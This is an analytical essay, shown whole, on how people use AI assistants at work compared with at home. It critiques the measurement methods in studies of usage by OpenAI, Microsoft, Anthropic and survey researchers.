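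The same pattern holds across job titles. Engineers are especially likely to use ChatGPT Enterprise for debugging, accountants for tax, and sales and marketing staff for sales and marketing, but writing and technical help remain the core uses in every group. At the average firm, engineering and technical staff make up about 11% of weekly users, executives, founders and partners 9%, finance and marketing staff 5% each, and sales staff 4%. OpenAI doesn't know how many people each customer employs in each role, so these shares can't be converted into adoption rates. Among users, analysts and marketers send more messages than the average colleague, and executives send fewer.

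Industries also differ in which firms buy an assistant. Among American public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-customer. Firms with more plant and equipment per employee were generally less likely to adopt, other things being equal. Manufacturers in the ChatGPT Enterprise data may therefore be less typical of their industry than banks are of theirs, and the gap between the two industries as a whole is probably wider than the gap between their users.

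### The AI applicability score

Microsoft's researchers go from conversations to jobs with the AI applicability score. It measures how far the activities seen in AI conversations cover the work of an occupation:

score for one side = Σ (w × c × s), over activities that make up at least 0.05% of the total

Here w is the activity's weight in the occupation's work, c is the completion rate, and s is the scope score, the percentage of conversations in which the assistant could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The researchers calculate the sum once for user goals and once for AI actions, then average the two.

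Take an invented hotel events coordinator with three activities. The figures for user goals might be:

| Activity | Weight (w) | Completion (c) | Scope (s) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Respond to customer problems | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Arrange furniture | 0.2 | Below the floor | Below the floor | 0 |

The user-goal score is 0.39. If the same sum for AI actions came to 0.31, the coordinator's score would be 0.35.

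The events coordinators' score would be 0.35 even if none of them had ever opened Copilot Chat, because the completion and scope figures come from everyone who edits documents or answers customers with the assistant, whatever their job. The score measures how closely the activities on an occupation's O\*NET list resemble those that office workers in general bring to Copilot Chat. It is not a usage rate, and it is not the percentage of the job that AI can do, since completion and scope are percentages of conversations rather than of working time.

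Computer and mathematical jobs score highest, at 0.64. Because completion can't exceed 100%, that score requires an average scope score of at least 64%, which is more plausible under the paper's looser "moderate or above" rule than under its stricter one. Job families that do information work all score 0.40 or more, those that work mainly with physical things score 0.25 or less, and none fall in between.

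Occupation groups with the same score can do quite different work. Administrative support jobs and art, design and media jobs both score 0.55. Creative thinking accounts for much more of the score in the arts, while processing information and dealing with people outside the organization account for more of it in administration. This breakdown is more useful than the ranking for a company deciding what to build for which staff.

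### How a platform's users shape the scores

Economists now use scores built from chat records to study whether AI is changing employment. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that such scores mix up two things: how well AI suits an occupation's tasks, and how many people from that occupation happen to use the product. They measure the second with a ratio:

ψ = occupation's share of the platform's conversations / occupation's share of employment

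Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer product, about 9 times their share of jobs. They account for 52% of the company's enterprise traffic, about 15 times their share of jobs. Food preparation workers have 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of 0.08.

Yin and Ogut then took a published exposure score, which multiplies capability ratings by conversation shares, and rebuilt it ten times, changing only the source of the conversations. The sources were several releases of Anthropic's data and Microsoft's Bing Copilot study. For each version, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher scores. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's earliest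 consumer data and 0.22 using its latest. Replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate every time.

The correction divides each occupation's score by ψ, so that the occupation counts in proportion to its workforce. This shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% in Anthropic's data, to a level indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% in the Bing data, where it remained significant. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme, ranking occupations by platform data would send 39% of the money to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

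The paper makes a persuasive case that these scores aren't fixed facts about occupations, but it is less convincing that the user base explains everything. The "enterprise" channel is API traffic, so it differs from consumer chat in both who uses the model and how they use it. Anthropic also infers occupations from conversations, by matching the text to an O\*NET task and the task to an occupation, so a marketer who asks for a short script adds to the programmers' share.

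Microsoft's applicability score is less affected by this problem, because an activity's share of conversations only determines whether the activity meets the minimum to be counted. The number of users in an occupation can still change its score. Suppose surveyors are one in 1,000 of Copilot Chat's users, and a third of their conversations concern an activity that nobody else does. The activity's share is 0.033%, which is below the minimum, so it adds nothing to their score. If twice as many surveyors used Copilot Chat in the same way, the share would be 0.067% and the activity would count in full.

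### Is the missing work the "next frontier"?

Counts and colleagues use the gaps in Copilot Chat to predict where it will grow. They estimated how much of each activity three industries do, from O\*NET and official employment figures, and looked for activities that don't appear in the conversations of 5 to 11 heavy-using companies in each industry. The "Present" column below is a simple subtraction:

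| Industry | Activities in the industry | Absent from Copilot Chat | Present | Absent activities' share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 238 | 140 | 98 | 36.6% |
| Consulting | 315 | 217 | 98 | 46.9% |
| Manufacturing | 295 | 199 | 96 | 56.7% |

The number of activities present is almost the same in banking, consulting and manufacturing, probably because of the method. "Absent" means below the reporting floor of 0.05%, and each industry had a sample of about 17,500 conversations. If the researchers applied the floor within each industry, an activity needed the equivalent of roughly nine conversations to count as present. Three samples of the same size, each with a few large activities and many small ones, will have about the same number of activities above the floor. The number absent then depends mostly on how many activities were on the industry's list.

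The list for consulting includes 315 of the 332 activities in O\*NET. Employing a few cleaners or warehouse staff is presumably enough to add their activities to the list.

Many of the absent activities appear elsewhere in Copilot Chat. The paper's example for consulting, "Evaluate production inputs or outputs", is on the paper's list of activities above the floor in the main sample. That list has 169 activities. Only 17 activities in all of O\*NET are missing from consulting's list, so at least 152 of the 169 belong to consulting. Only 98 count as present there, so at least 54 of the absent activities are in the main sample, as something users wanted or something the assistant did.

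The last column of the table is more informative than the counts, because it weights activities by how much work they involve, and it puts the three industries in a plausible order. But work can be missing from the chats for several reasons, and few of them point to growth:

- **Physical work.** The example for manufacturing is assembling products. Across the whole labour market, handling objects and general physical activity account for 23% of work and almost none of Copilot Chat use.
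- **Other tools.** Claims adjusters and insurance underwriters have their own software, as Counts and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Labelling.** The example for banking is negotiating contracts. A banker who asks for a firmer version of an email to the other side is negotiating, but the classifier would probably record editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations.

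The paper accepts that physical work may not suit current AI, but points out that these are largely information industries, where new capabilities and more specialised products could open up more of the work. The best evidence for this comes from activities that are present but rare, rather than from the count of absent ones. Banks and consultancies devote about the same share of Copilot Chat use to evaluating the quality or accuracy of data, yet banks do far more of that work. The same classifier labelled both sets of conversations, so if it misses data checks equally often in each, labelling errors can't explain why the banks' share isn't higher. Something about banking, such as its rules or existing software, seems to be holding use down, and a product designed for underwriters might change that.

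The forecast also depends on use drifting towards the mix of work that people do, and so far there is little sign of this. Across the activities seen in Copilot Chat, the correlation between an activity's share of user goals and its share of work in the labour market is −0.01. Editing is far more common in the chats than in job descriptions, which probably lowers the correlation. Even so, a product that had been on sale for more than two years might have shown some positive correlation.

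The trend over time doesn't support the forecast either. Information Inquiry and Content Refinement correspond roughly to activities that are already far more common in Copilot Chat than in the workforce. Their combined share of messages rose from just under 60% in June 2025 to 61.5% in September. One category's share grew as the other's shrank, and the share for the rest of office work did not grow.

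### Doing work that belongs to another job

All these comparisons rely on O\*NET's lists of which tasks belong to which occupation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in July 2026, measured how often people use ChatGPT for tasks listed under another occupation, which it calls task crossover. It used more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight occupational groups. The job information came from ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for smaller organisations, and the messages came from the same people's individual accounts. OpenAI warns against applying the results to ChatGPT Enterprise.

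A model matched each message to one detailed O\*NET activity, and the researchers sorted the messages into three classes. Out of 1,000 messages, about 615 were generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, 218 concerned the user's own occupation, and 168 concerned another one. OpenAI reports the crossover in two ways:

- As a share of all work messages: 168 / 1,000, or 16.8%
- As a share of occupation-specific messages: 168 / (168 + 218), or 43.5%

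The second percentage, which has attracted more attention, excludes the three-fifths of messages that belong to no particular job, so it does not mean that people spend nearly half their AI use on other people's jobs. It also depends heavily on which activities the researchers counted as generic. They included activities that resembled the work of most of the occupational groups, then made some changes by hand, such as adding editing. If they had counted half of the 168 crossover messages as generic, the two figures would have been 8.4% and 28%.

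Crossover makes up 77% of occupation-specific messages in customer experience, 75% in design and 69% in human resources, but only 28% in the lowest group. Of all the messages designers send, 35.2% concern other occupations' tasks, though elsewhere the report gives 30% as the highest share across the eight groups. Marketing tasks are the most common crossover tasks, at 8.9% of messages from people in other jobs, followed by engineering tasks at 7.4%. Design tasks account for only 1.7%. People outside marketing typically ask for a flyer or a social media post.

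People in small workspaces cross over slightly more. Among users who send a moderate number of messages, the share is 18.9% in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. OpenAI suggests that small firms have fewer specialists to ask. That explanation is reasonable, but the heaviest users show no steady trend, and a workspace can be much smaller than the company that pays for it.

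OpenAI's data can't establish that AI is making the boundaries between jobs more flexible, because they don't show how people worked before they had AI. In Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said, "The boundaries between jobs are likely already becoming more flexible due to AI." But an office manager in a firm of four people was probably making the flyers long before ChatGPT existed. Two of the most common crossover tasks are calculating financial data and troubleshooting computer applications, and a salesperson who works out a discount or asks why a spreadsheet has frozen hasn't taken over anyone's job. OpenAI's report acknowledges that it can't show how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

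OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), examines whether workers keep doing these tasks. It describes the tasks as becoming a regular part of how people use AI, and adds that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. The figures here come from an account by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社), *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). The researchers followed about 6,200 workers from April to July 2026. Crossover tasks that a worker had already tried made up 13.1% of their AI work activity in April, 20.5% in May, 24.0% in June and 25.9% in July.

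Some of that rise would happen even if people's habits never changed, because the list of tasks a person has already tried can only get longer. If someone picked five crossover tasks at random each month from the same 20, none of the first month's tasks would be repeats, but on average 25% would be in the second month, 44% in the third and 58% in the fourth. The real figures flatten out in the same way. How much of the rise this accounts for depends on how far back the researchers looked for earlier attempts, which is missing from the news account.

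A comparison between workers is more convincing. Someone who used AI for a particular crossover task one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't used it for that task. Some of the gap must come from people whose jobs already included the task. Most people did not return to the task the next month. Colleagues seem to matter only a little, since 3.1% of workers took up a task the month after someone else in their workplace had used AI for it, compared with 2.5% where nobody had.

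Which task it is makes more difference:

| Crossover task | Workers who used AI for it again the month after their first use |
|---|---|
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Creating marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to customers | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

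财联社 attributes the pattern to risk, since a mistake in a marketing email does less harm than a mistake about the law. Risk may well be part of the reason, but the tasks also come up at different rates. A designer at a small firm may write to customers every week and need legal research twice a year, so a month without a legal question doesn't mean the designer has gone back to asking a lawyer.

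## How does workplace use differ from consumer use?

In June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to paid work, while only about 10% of Copilot Chat use is personal. A direct comparison of the two mostly shows that people ask about personal matters, such as cooking and health, at home. It is more useful to compare the work people do on personal accounts with the work they do through an employer's assistant, where the differences are much smaller.

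### Personal ChatGPT accounts

The 73% comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 study of the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. They excluded OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Education plans, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, closed accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. Excluding people who opted out probably lowers the measured work share, because those who handle confidential material have more reason to opt out. Excluding people who don't log in probably raises it, because they probably ask quick everyday questions.

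The work share fell from 47% to 27% in a year, but work use itself more than tripled:

| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Everything else | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |

The share fell mainly within groups of people who had joined at the same time, so an influx of newcomers with different habits doesn't explain the drop.

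The study also sorted messages into seven topics. Practical Guidance is advice tailored to the person, including tutoring, how-to help and ideas. Seeking Information is looking up facts that should be the same for everyone. Technical Help covers calculation, data analysis and programming. The last column below is my arithmetic, which assumes that 27% of messages were for work:

| Topic, July 2025 | All messages | Work messages | Other messages |
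|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 24% | 40% | 18% |
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 24% | 31% |
| Technical Help | 5% | 10% | 3% |

Seeking Information was another 24% of all messages. Writing is therefore the leading topic at work and third at best outside it. In about two-thirds of writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supplied. If that also holds at work, such requests are about 27% of work messages, close to the roughly 28% for Content Refinement in Copilot Chat. OpenAI's figure also includes translations and summaries, so the two figures are less comparable than they appear.

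OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. In the 2025 study, these "Doing" messages made up 56% of work messages and 40% of all messages, so they were already between 1.6 and 2.2 times as common at work as elsewhere, depending on how much of that year's sample was work. The same study found that "Asking" messages, which request information or advice, were growing faster than "Doing" messages.

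Multimedia is the fastest-growing use, according to the August release, at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. The 2025 study found a share of just over 7% in July 2025, so the gain over a year was small, although the share has risen steadily during 2026. Images seem to be mainly a consumer use. In Copilot Chat, image analysis is about half a percent of messages, and creating visual designs is 2% of user goals.

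The work share in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts "continued in line with past trends." That could mean the work share kept falling or held steady, so the 27% is best treated as a figure for mid-2025.

### Phones, desktops and office hours

Consumer and office use also differ by device and time of day. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's consumer Copilot, sampled at about 144,000 a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025. They excluded all enterprise traffic and anyone signed in with a company or school account. A classifier gave each conversation one of 30 topics and one of 11 intents.

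Technology was the most common topic overall, followed by "Work and Career" and then "Health and Fitness". On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour, and no kind of work request was in the monthly top ten. On desktops, "Work and Career" overtook technology between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends.

Work topics still ranked this high after the researchers removed enterprise accounts, which they take as a sign that the boundary between professional and personal computing is permeable. I think they are right, with two reservations. They report ranks rather than shares, so the top topic of 30 might account for 8% of conversations or 30%. "Work and Career" also includes career development, so it covers people updating a CV to leave their current employer.

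Employees mostly use Copilot Chat alongside their documents during working hours, so comparing it with a consumer chatbot partly reflects where and when people use each one. Timing alone can change what people use an assistant for. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence peaked slightly at 10 to 11 a.m., and recipe requests at 6 p.m. were 2.3 times their average.

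### Bing Copilot and Claude

Only half of the 200,000 conversations in the Bing Copilot study are a representative sample. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the other 100,000 because the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used them to study satisfaction. All the conversations took place in the United States between January and September 2024.

In Bing Copilot, the most common user goals were gathering information and writing. In Copilot Chat, editing is 22% of user goals, and gathering information from physical or electronic sources is only 2%. Some of that contrast must come from Bing Copilot being attached to a search engine. Some also comes from the lack of a filter for work, because the Bing pipeline counted anything that resembled a work activity in O\*NET, whoever was doing it. "Perform athletic activities" was 47 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, and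 "Prepare foods or beverages" was 15 times as common, though few of those users can have been doing these things for a living.

Consumer use looked very different in Anthropic's first Economic Index study, by Handa and colleagues. People worked with Claude in 57% of conversations and handed a task over in 43%. The study drew on more than 4 million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, according to Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Others give a figure of about 1 million, which probably describes one of several samples.

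Programming made up 33% of the work-related Claude conversations, and OpenAI's researchers contrast this with 4.2% for ChatGPT. However, the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including homework and small talk. Technical Help, which includes programming, fell from 18% to just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages between July 2024 and July 2025. Among work uses alone, programming was therefore probably two or three times as common on Claude, or a little more, rather than eight times. Even so, the gap between these two consumer products is wider than most of the gaps between consumer and workplace use, so whether a workplace product looks typical or unusual depends on which chatbot it is compared with.

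### Copilot Chat and ChatGPT on the same list

Counts and colleagues' main comparison is between Copilot Chat and the work-related part of consumer ChatGPT use. Their intents don't match OpenAI's topics, so they assigned each of their narrower intents to a topic by hand. For example, analysing an image went to Multimedia and analysing Excel data to Technical Help.

Writing is the most common topic in both Copilot Chat and ChatGPT's work use. The shares of Seeking Information and Practical Guidance are "nearly reversed", with ChatGPT users asking for guidance more often than for information and Copilot Chat users doing the opposite. Technical Help is 14% of Copilot Chat use and 10% of ChatGPT's work use. About a third of Seeking Information requests in Copilot Chat concern the user's own company, and Counts and colleagues presume such requests are almost absent from ChatGPT.

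Both studies classified one message per conversation, so the counting rule can't have caused the differences between them, though it might in a comparison with ChatGPT Enterprise.

**Company data.** Questions about the company are the best-supported explanation for the reversal, since Copilot Chat can reach the organisation's files and mail. A rough estimate of their effect is possible. Practical Guidance was 24% of ChatGPT's work messages. If the reversal were exact, Copilot's Seeking Information would also be 24%. Suppose the smaller topic on each side were 14%, and then remove the company questions, which are a third of 24%, or 8 points:

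| Topic | ChatGPT at work | Copilot Chat | Copilot Chat without company questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | 17% |
| Practical Guidance | 24% | 14% | 15% |

By these numbers, company questions explain about 7 points of the 10-point gap in information and hardly any of the gap in guidance, though only the 24% for ChatGPT is a published figure. Access to company data gives people a good reason to look up more but little reason to ask for less advice.

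The gap in guidance could easily come from how Microsoft's researchers mapped their intents to OpenAI's topics. OpenAI separates information from guidance by whether the answer depends on the person asking. In its example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan that suits one runner is guidance. Microsoft's researchers did not build their intents around that distinction, and they assign every message in an intent to the same topic. An employee who asks how to claim for a train ticket bought on a personal card might be looking up a company rule or asking for how-to advice, and a classifier using OpenAI's definitions could well label the message differently from one using Microsoft's.

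The shares of conversations about facts and advice nearly swap between Copilot Chat and ChatGPT, so their sum is about the same for both. People probably use the two assistants about equally often at work to find something out, but the split between facts and advice is uncertain.

Technical Help, which makes up 14% of Copilot use and 10% of ChatGPT use, has a similar problem. Research and data analysis staff devote 16% of their Copilot Chat messages to programming, more than double the average, so the average is about 8% or less. Adding all of Analytical Reasoning, at about 4%, gives at most 12%. The most likely source of the remaining two points or more is requests for technical support. OpenAI's list would probably count a question about a printer that won't connect as how-to advice, which belongs to Practical Guidance. Without such requests, Copilot's share of Technical Help would fall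 to 12% or less, and its share of guidance would rise.

The Copilot data come from February 2026 and the ChatGPT data from no later than mid-2025, and ChatGPT's mix of uses was changing fast. Technical Help's share of ChatGPT's work messages fell by about 8 points in the year to July 2025. That is twice the gap that Counts and colleagues found, so ChatGPT figures from a year earlier would have put ChatGPT ahead in that category. Information's share may have risen. OpenAI's update for early 2026 lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer plans, which suggests that part of the reversal had disappeared by the time Microsoft took its sample.

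The ChatGPT data includes only work messages, while the Copilot data appears to include all messages, about a tenth of them personal. If half of those personal messages were Seeking Information, removing them would cut that category's share from 24% to about 21%. This also narrows the gap, though by less than the company questions do.

Workplace and consumer users differ in age, language and probably occupation. Nearly half of adults' messages in OpenAI's 2025 study came from people under 26. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active individual users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Time since signing up also matters. After six months, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

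Differences in users' jobs could explain only part of the 10-point gap between ChatGPT and Copilot in the share of messages used to look things up. Across Microsoft's 20 job groups, that share ranges from 26% among marketers to 39% among engineers, scientists and security staff. Even if everyone using ChatGPT for work behaved like a marketer, their share would be only about 7 points below the Copilot average. A realistic mix of jobs would explain 2 or 3 points. These estimates assume that people in the same job use both products alike, which nobody has tested.

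I suspect that company data accounts for most of the real difference in information seeking, and that the mapping accounts for much of the difference in guidance. The lead for writing is more certain because the margin is wide and both companies define the categories involved in much the same way.

### Is Copilot Chat more analytical?

Counts and colleagues also compare the two products by O\*NET's generalized work activities. People use Copilot Chat relatively more for "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", getting, processing and evaluating information, and analysis and strategy, while they use ChatGPT relatively more for creative thinking and interpreting information. The researchers conclude that the analytical and decision-oriented work of enterprises shapes how people use Copilot.

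The evidence for the researchers' conclusion is weaker than the category labels suggest, because editing probably accounts for nearly four-fifths of "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" in Copilot Chat. A higher share for Copilot in that category could mean that its users edit more, or that Microsoft's classifier recognises editing more readily than OpenAI's does. The researchers note that the classification procedures differ somewhat. Smaller categories, such as processing information and analysing data, are better evidence because editing doesn't inflate them.

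OpenAI's consumer study also found that "Getting Information" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" were both among the five most common activities in work use for nearly every occupation, from management to administrative jobs. If decision-making is this common when people use consumer assistants for work, their use of an employer's assistant may differ only in degree.

### Work on a personal account is still not enterprise use

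Even a perfect filter for work messages would not make consumer logs equivalent to enterprise logs. OpenAI's classifier labels a message as work if it seems likely to be part of some work or employment, such as "rewrite this HR complaint". Freelancers, shop owners and people with a business idea can all send such messages without an employer who provides an assistant.

This group appears to be substantial in Claude's logs. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 80% of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work, as were 81% of those that produced a blog post or article. The plans people requested for work were mostly business ideas or content strategies. In every group of countries, conversations about starting a business were most common on Saturdays and Sundays, when most companies' staff are away from their desks. Anthropic (2026) treats chat on Claude.ai as consumer use and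 its API traffic as mostly business use, so much of the work in the chat data may be of this kind.

The text of a request often doesn't show whether it is for work. In the June data, 42% of translations were for work and 44% were personal, while 44% of plans and strategies were for work and 49% were personal. Most of the rest were coursework.

Consumer logs also include employees who use personal accounts for their employer's work. Their requests may be just like those in Copilot Chat, but without the company's files. Nobody can count these employees from the consumer data, which don't record whether a user's employer provides an assistant.

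The number of workers with an assistant from their employer also changes over time, which affects the trend in the work share of consumer use. Suppose 100 people each send ten work messages and ten personal ones a day from their own accounts. Thirty of them then get an assistant from their employer and move all their work to it. The consumer logs now contain 700 work messages and 1,000 personal ones a day, so the work share has dropped from 50% to 41%, although nobody uses AI less for work. OpenAI's finding that the share fell within each group of existing users is compatible with this kind of migration. Non-work messages grew eightfold, so new personal use was the main cause of the fall, but some migration probably happened as well.

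OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October with figures to September, excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". As more employers buy assistants and more programmers move to agents, the work that stays on personal accounts will come increasingly from the self-employed and from people whose employers don't provide an assistant. The work share of consumer ChatGPT could then become a less accurate measure of office work each year, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

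## Why do surveys and conversation logs give different answers?

Surveys and conversation logs give different answers because they count different things and because the same O\*NET label covers different kinds of work in each. The O\*NET activity "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of chats in OpenAI's consumer logs, but 0.1% of the uses that workers report in the most detailed survey of how Americans use generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues, who run the survey, compared it with three sets of logs and found large disagreements with all of them. A related disagreement, over whether executives or junior staff use AI more, comes mostly from differences in what researchers count.

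### How the survey works

The Real-Time Population Survey has run online since 2020 and covers American adults aged 18 to 64. It has asked about AI use for specific tasks since August 2025. The comparison uses the four waves from that month to May 2026. Each had about 5,000 respondents, and nearly 14,000 people across the four had jobs. The survey company Qualtrics recruits respondents from its panel of about 15 million people. The researchers weight the answers to match the mix of ages, education levels, occupations and other characteristics in the US government's monthly labour force survey.

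Workers type in their occupation and choose from the official job titles the questionnaire suggests. It then shows them ten O\*NET activities, and they tick the ones that are part of their jobs, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work also tick the ones it regularly helps them with.

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues describe this use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

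Whether someone uses AI depends more on the person than on the task. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the worker together explain 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. Conversation logs can't show this because they leave out non-users. Bick and colleagues suspect that experience with AI matters. Among workers who use AI, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks.

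### Why an equally popular task can be rare in the logs

Suppose that workers answered perfectly and classifiers never made a mistake. A survey and a log could still rank tasks differently, because the volume of chats about a task depends on more than how many people use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write the relationship as:

chats about a task = ω × a × n

As in their productivity formula, ω is the task's share of all work and a is its adoption rate. The new term, n, is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once. The first two multiplied together give the share of all work that consists of people doing this task with AI, and n turns those occasions into chats. To compare two tasks in the logs, divide one result by the other:

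chats about task 1 / chats about task 2 = (ω₁ / ω₂) × (a₁ / a₂) × (n₁ / n₂)

The two adoption rates can be identical and the volumes still far apart. Here is an invented economy with 10,000 pieces of work to do, in which a chat means a single message:

| | Drafting reports | Checking contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work (ω) | 5% | 2% |
| Pieces of work | 500 | 200 |
| Adoption rate (a) | 40% | 40% |
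| Pieces of work done with AI | 200 | 80 |
| Messages each time (n) | 4 | 1 |
| Messages in the logs | 800 | 80 |

People who draft reports and people who check contracts are equally likely to use AI for the task, but the logs contain ten times as many messages about reports because drafting them is 2.5 times as common and takes four times as many messages. If only 10% of the people who draft reports used AI, a quarter of the rate for contracts, the logs would still contain 200 messages about reports, more than twice as many as about contracts. Someone reading only the logs would wrongly conclude that AI was more widely adopted for reports.

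In practice, n reflects differences in how often adopters use AI as well as the length of an exchange. The survey counts a worker as using AI for a task if it "regularly" helps, which could mean with every report or with one in five.

Log shares can still be useful in a forecast if every task takes about the same number of chats. Bick and colleagues show that the gain in productivity across the economy would then be:

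gain = A × Σ (c × g)

The overall productivity gain from AI is the average gain on assisted work multiplied by the adoption rate averaged over all work. Suppose 60% of chats concern tasks that AI speeds up by 25%, and 40% concern tasks that it speeds up by 10%. Weighted by share of chats, the average gain on assisted work is 19%. The survey's published distribution of task adoption rates implies an average adoption rate of about 20%, so the overall gain would be about 3.8%. A forecaster who instead used 45%, the share of workers who use AI at all, would get 8.6%. Logs alone can't supply the average adoption rate because they don't record the work that people do without AI.

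### What the comparison found

Bick and colleagues converted the survey answers into shares so they could compare them with data from ChatGPT's personal accounts, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They counted each case of a worker using AI for a task once, and calculated a task's share as its percentage of all such cases. They did this for the 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs).

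A correlation of 1 means that two sets of shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A rank correlation compares only the order of the activities, so a few activities with very large shares can't dominate it.

| Pair | Correlation, 332 activities | Rank correlation, 332 activities | Correlation, 9 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
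| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The ordinary correlations are low between all the sources, including between different companies' logs. The Claude and Bing Copilot logs correlate less with each other than either does with the survey. But the rank correlations are higher among the three logs (0.62 to 0.69) than between any of them and the survey (0.35 to 0.57), so the logs have something in common that the survey lacks.

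The survey matches OpenAI's and Anthropic's data better when the activities are grouped, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from confusion between neighbouring activities. Grouping hardly improves the match with Microsoft's data, which come from Bing Copilot. A poor match there is unsurprising, because Bing Copilot is attached to a search engine and its conversations date from 2024 and mix private use with work, while the survey is later and asks about jobs.

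A handful of activities cause most of the disagreement. If you square the gap between the survey's share and the log's share for every activity and add up the results, one activity accounts for 50% of the total for OpenAI, 61% for Anthropic and 64% for Microsoft. It is a different activity each time:

| Activity (names shortened) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey | Workers whose occupation includes it |
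|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 43.0% |
| Ten largest activities in each source | 53% | 46% | 61% | 22% | |

Some of the difference in concentration would appear even if both methods were free of error. The survey counts each worker once per task, whether that person sends one message or a hundred, so its shares are closer to reach (the share of users who use AI for a task) than to message share. When Chatterji and colleagues computed both from the same ChatGPT Enterprise logs, messages were more concentrated in the top tasks than reach was.

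Chat intensity can't explain the gap for editing, however. If the survey and OpenAI's logs covered the same people and used labels the same way, dividing the log share by the survey share would show how many chats a task takes compared with the average. For editing, that is 15.1 / 0.1, or about 150 times the average, and between 100 and 300 times after allowing for rounding in the 0.1%. Editing a paragraph doesn't take that many chats, so "editing" must cover far more work in the logs than in the survey.

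The gap for Claude is smaller and easier to explain. Designing computer systems is about eight times as common in Claude's logs as in the survey. Yin and Ogut estimate that computer and mathematical occupations are over-represented about ninefold in Claude's consumer conversations, though their estimate is partly circular. A user base with so many programmers could produce most of the gap even if the labels are accurate.

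### Do classifiers choose labels that are too generic?

Bick and colleagues think the main problem is that a classifier doesn't know the user's job. Many O\*NET activities combine something a person does with the reason for doing it, and the reason depends on the occupation. Their example is an economics professor who asks AI for help analysing data for a research project. By O\*NET's logic, this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the most important activities of economics professors. A classifier that reads only the conversation may well choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

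Editing is the extreme case. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing, although far more people edit at work. For everyone else, O\*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. If a lawyer and a nurse each ask ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph, both requests fall under "Edit written materials or documents", so the label becomes a catch-all for editing done in many occupations.

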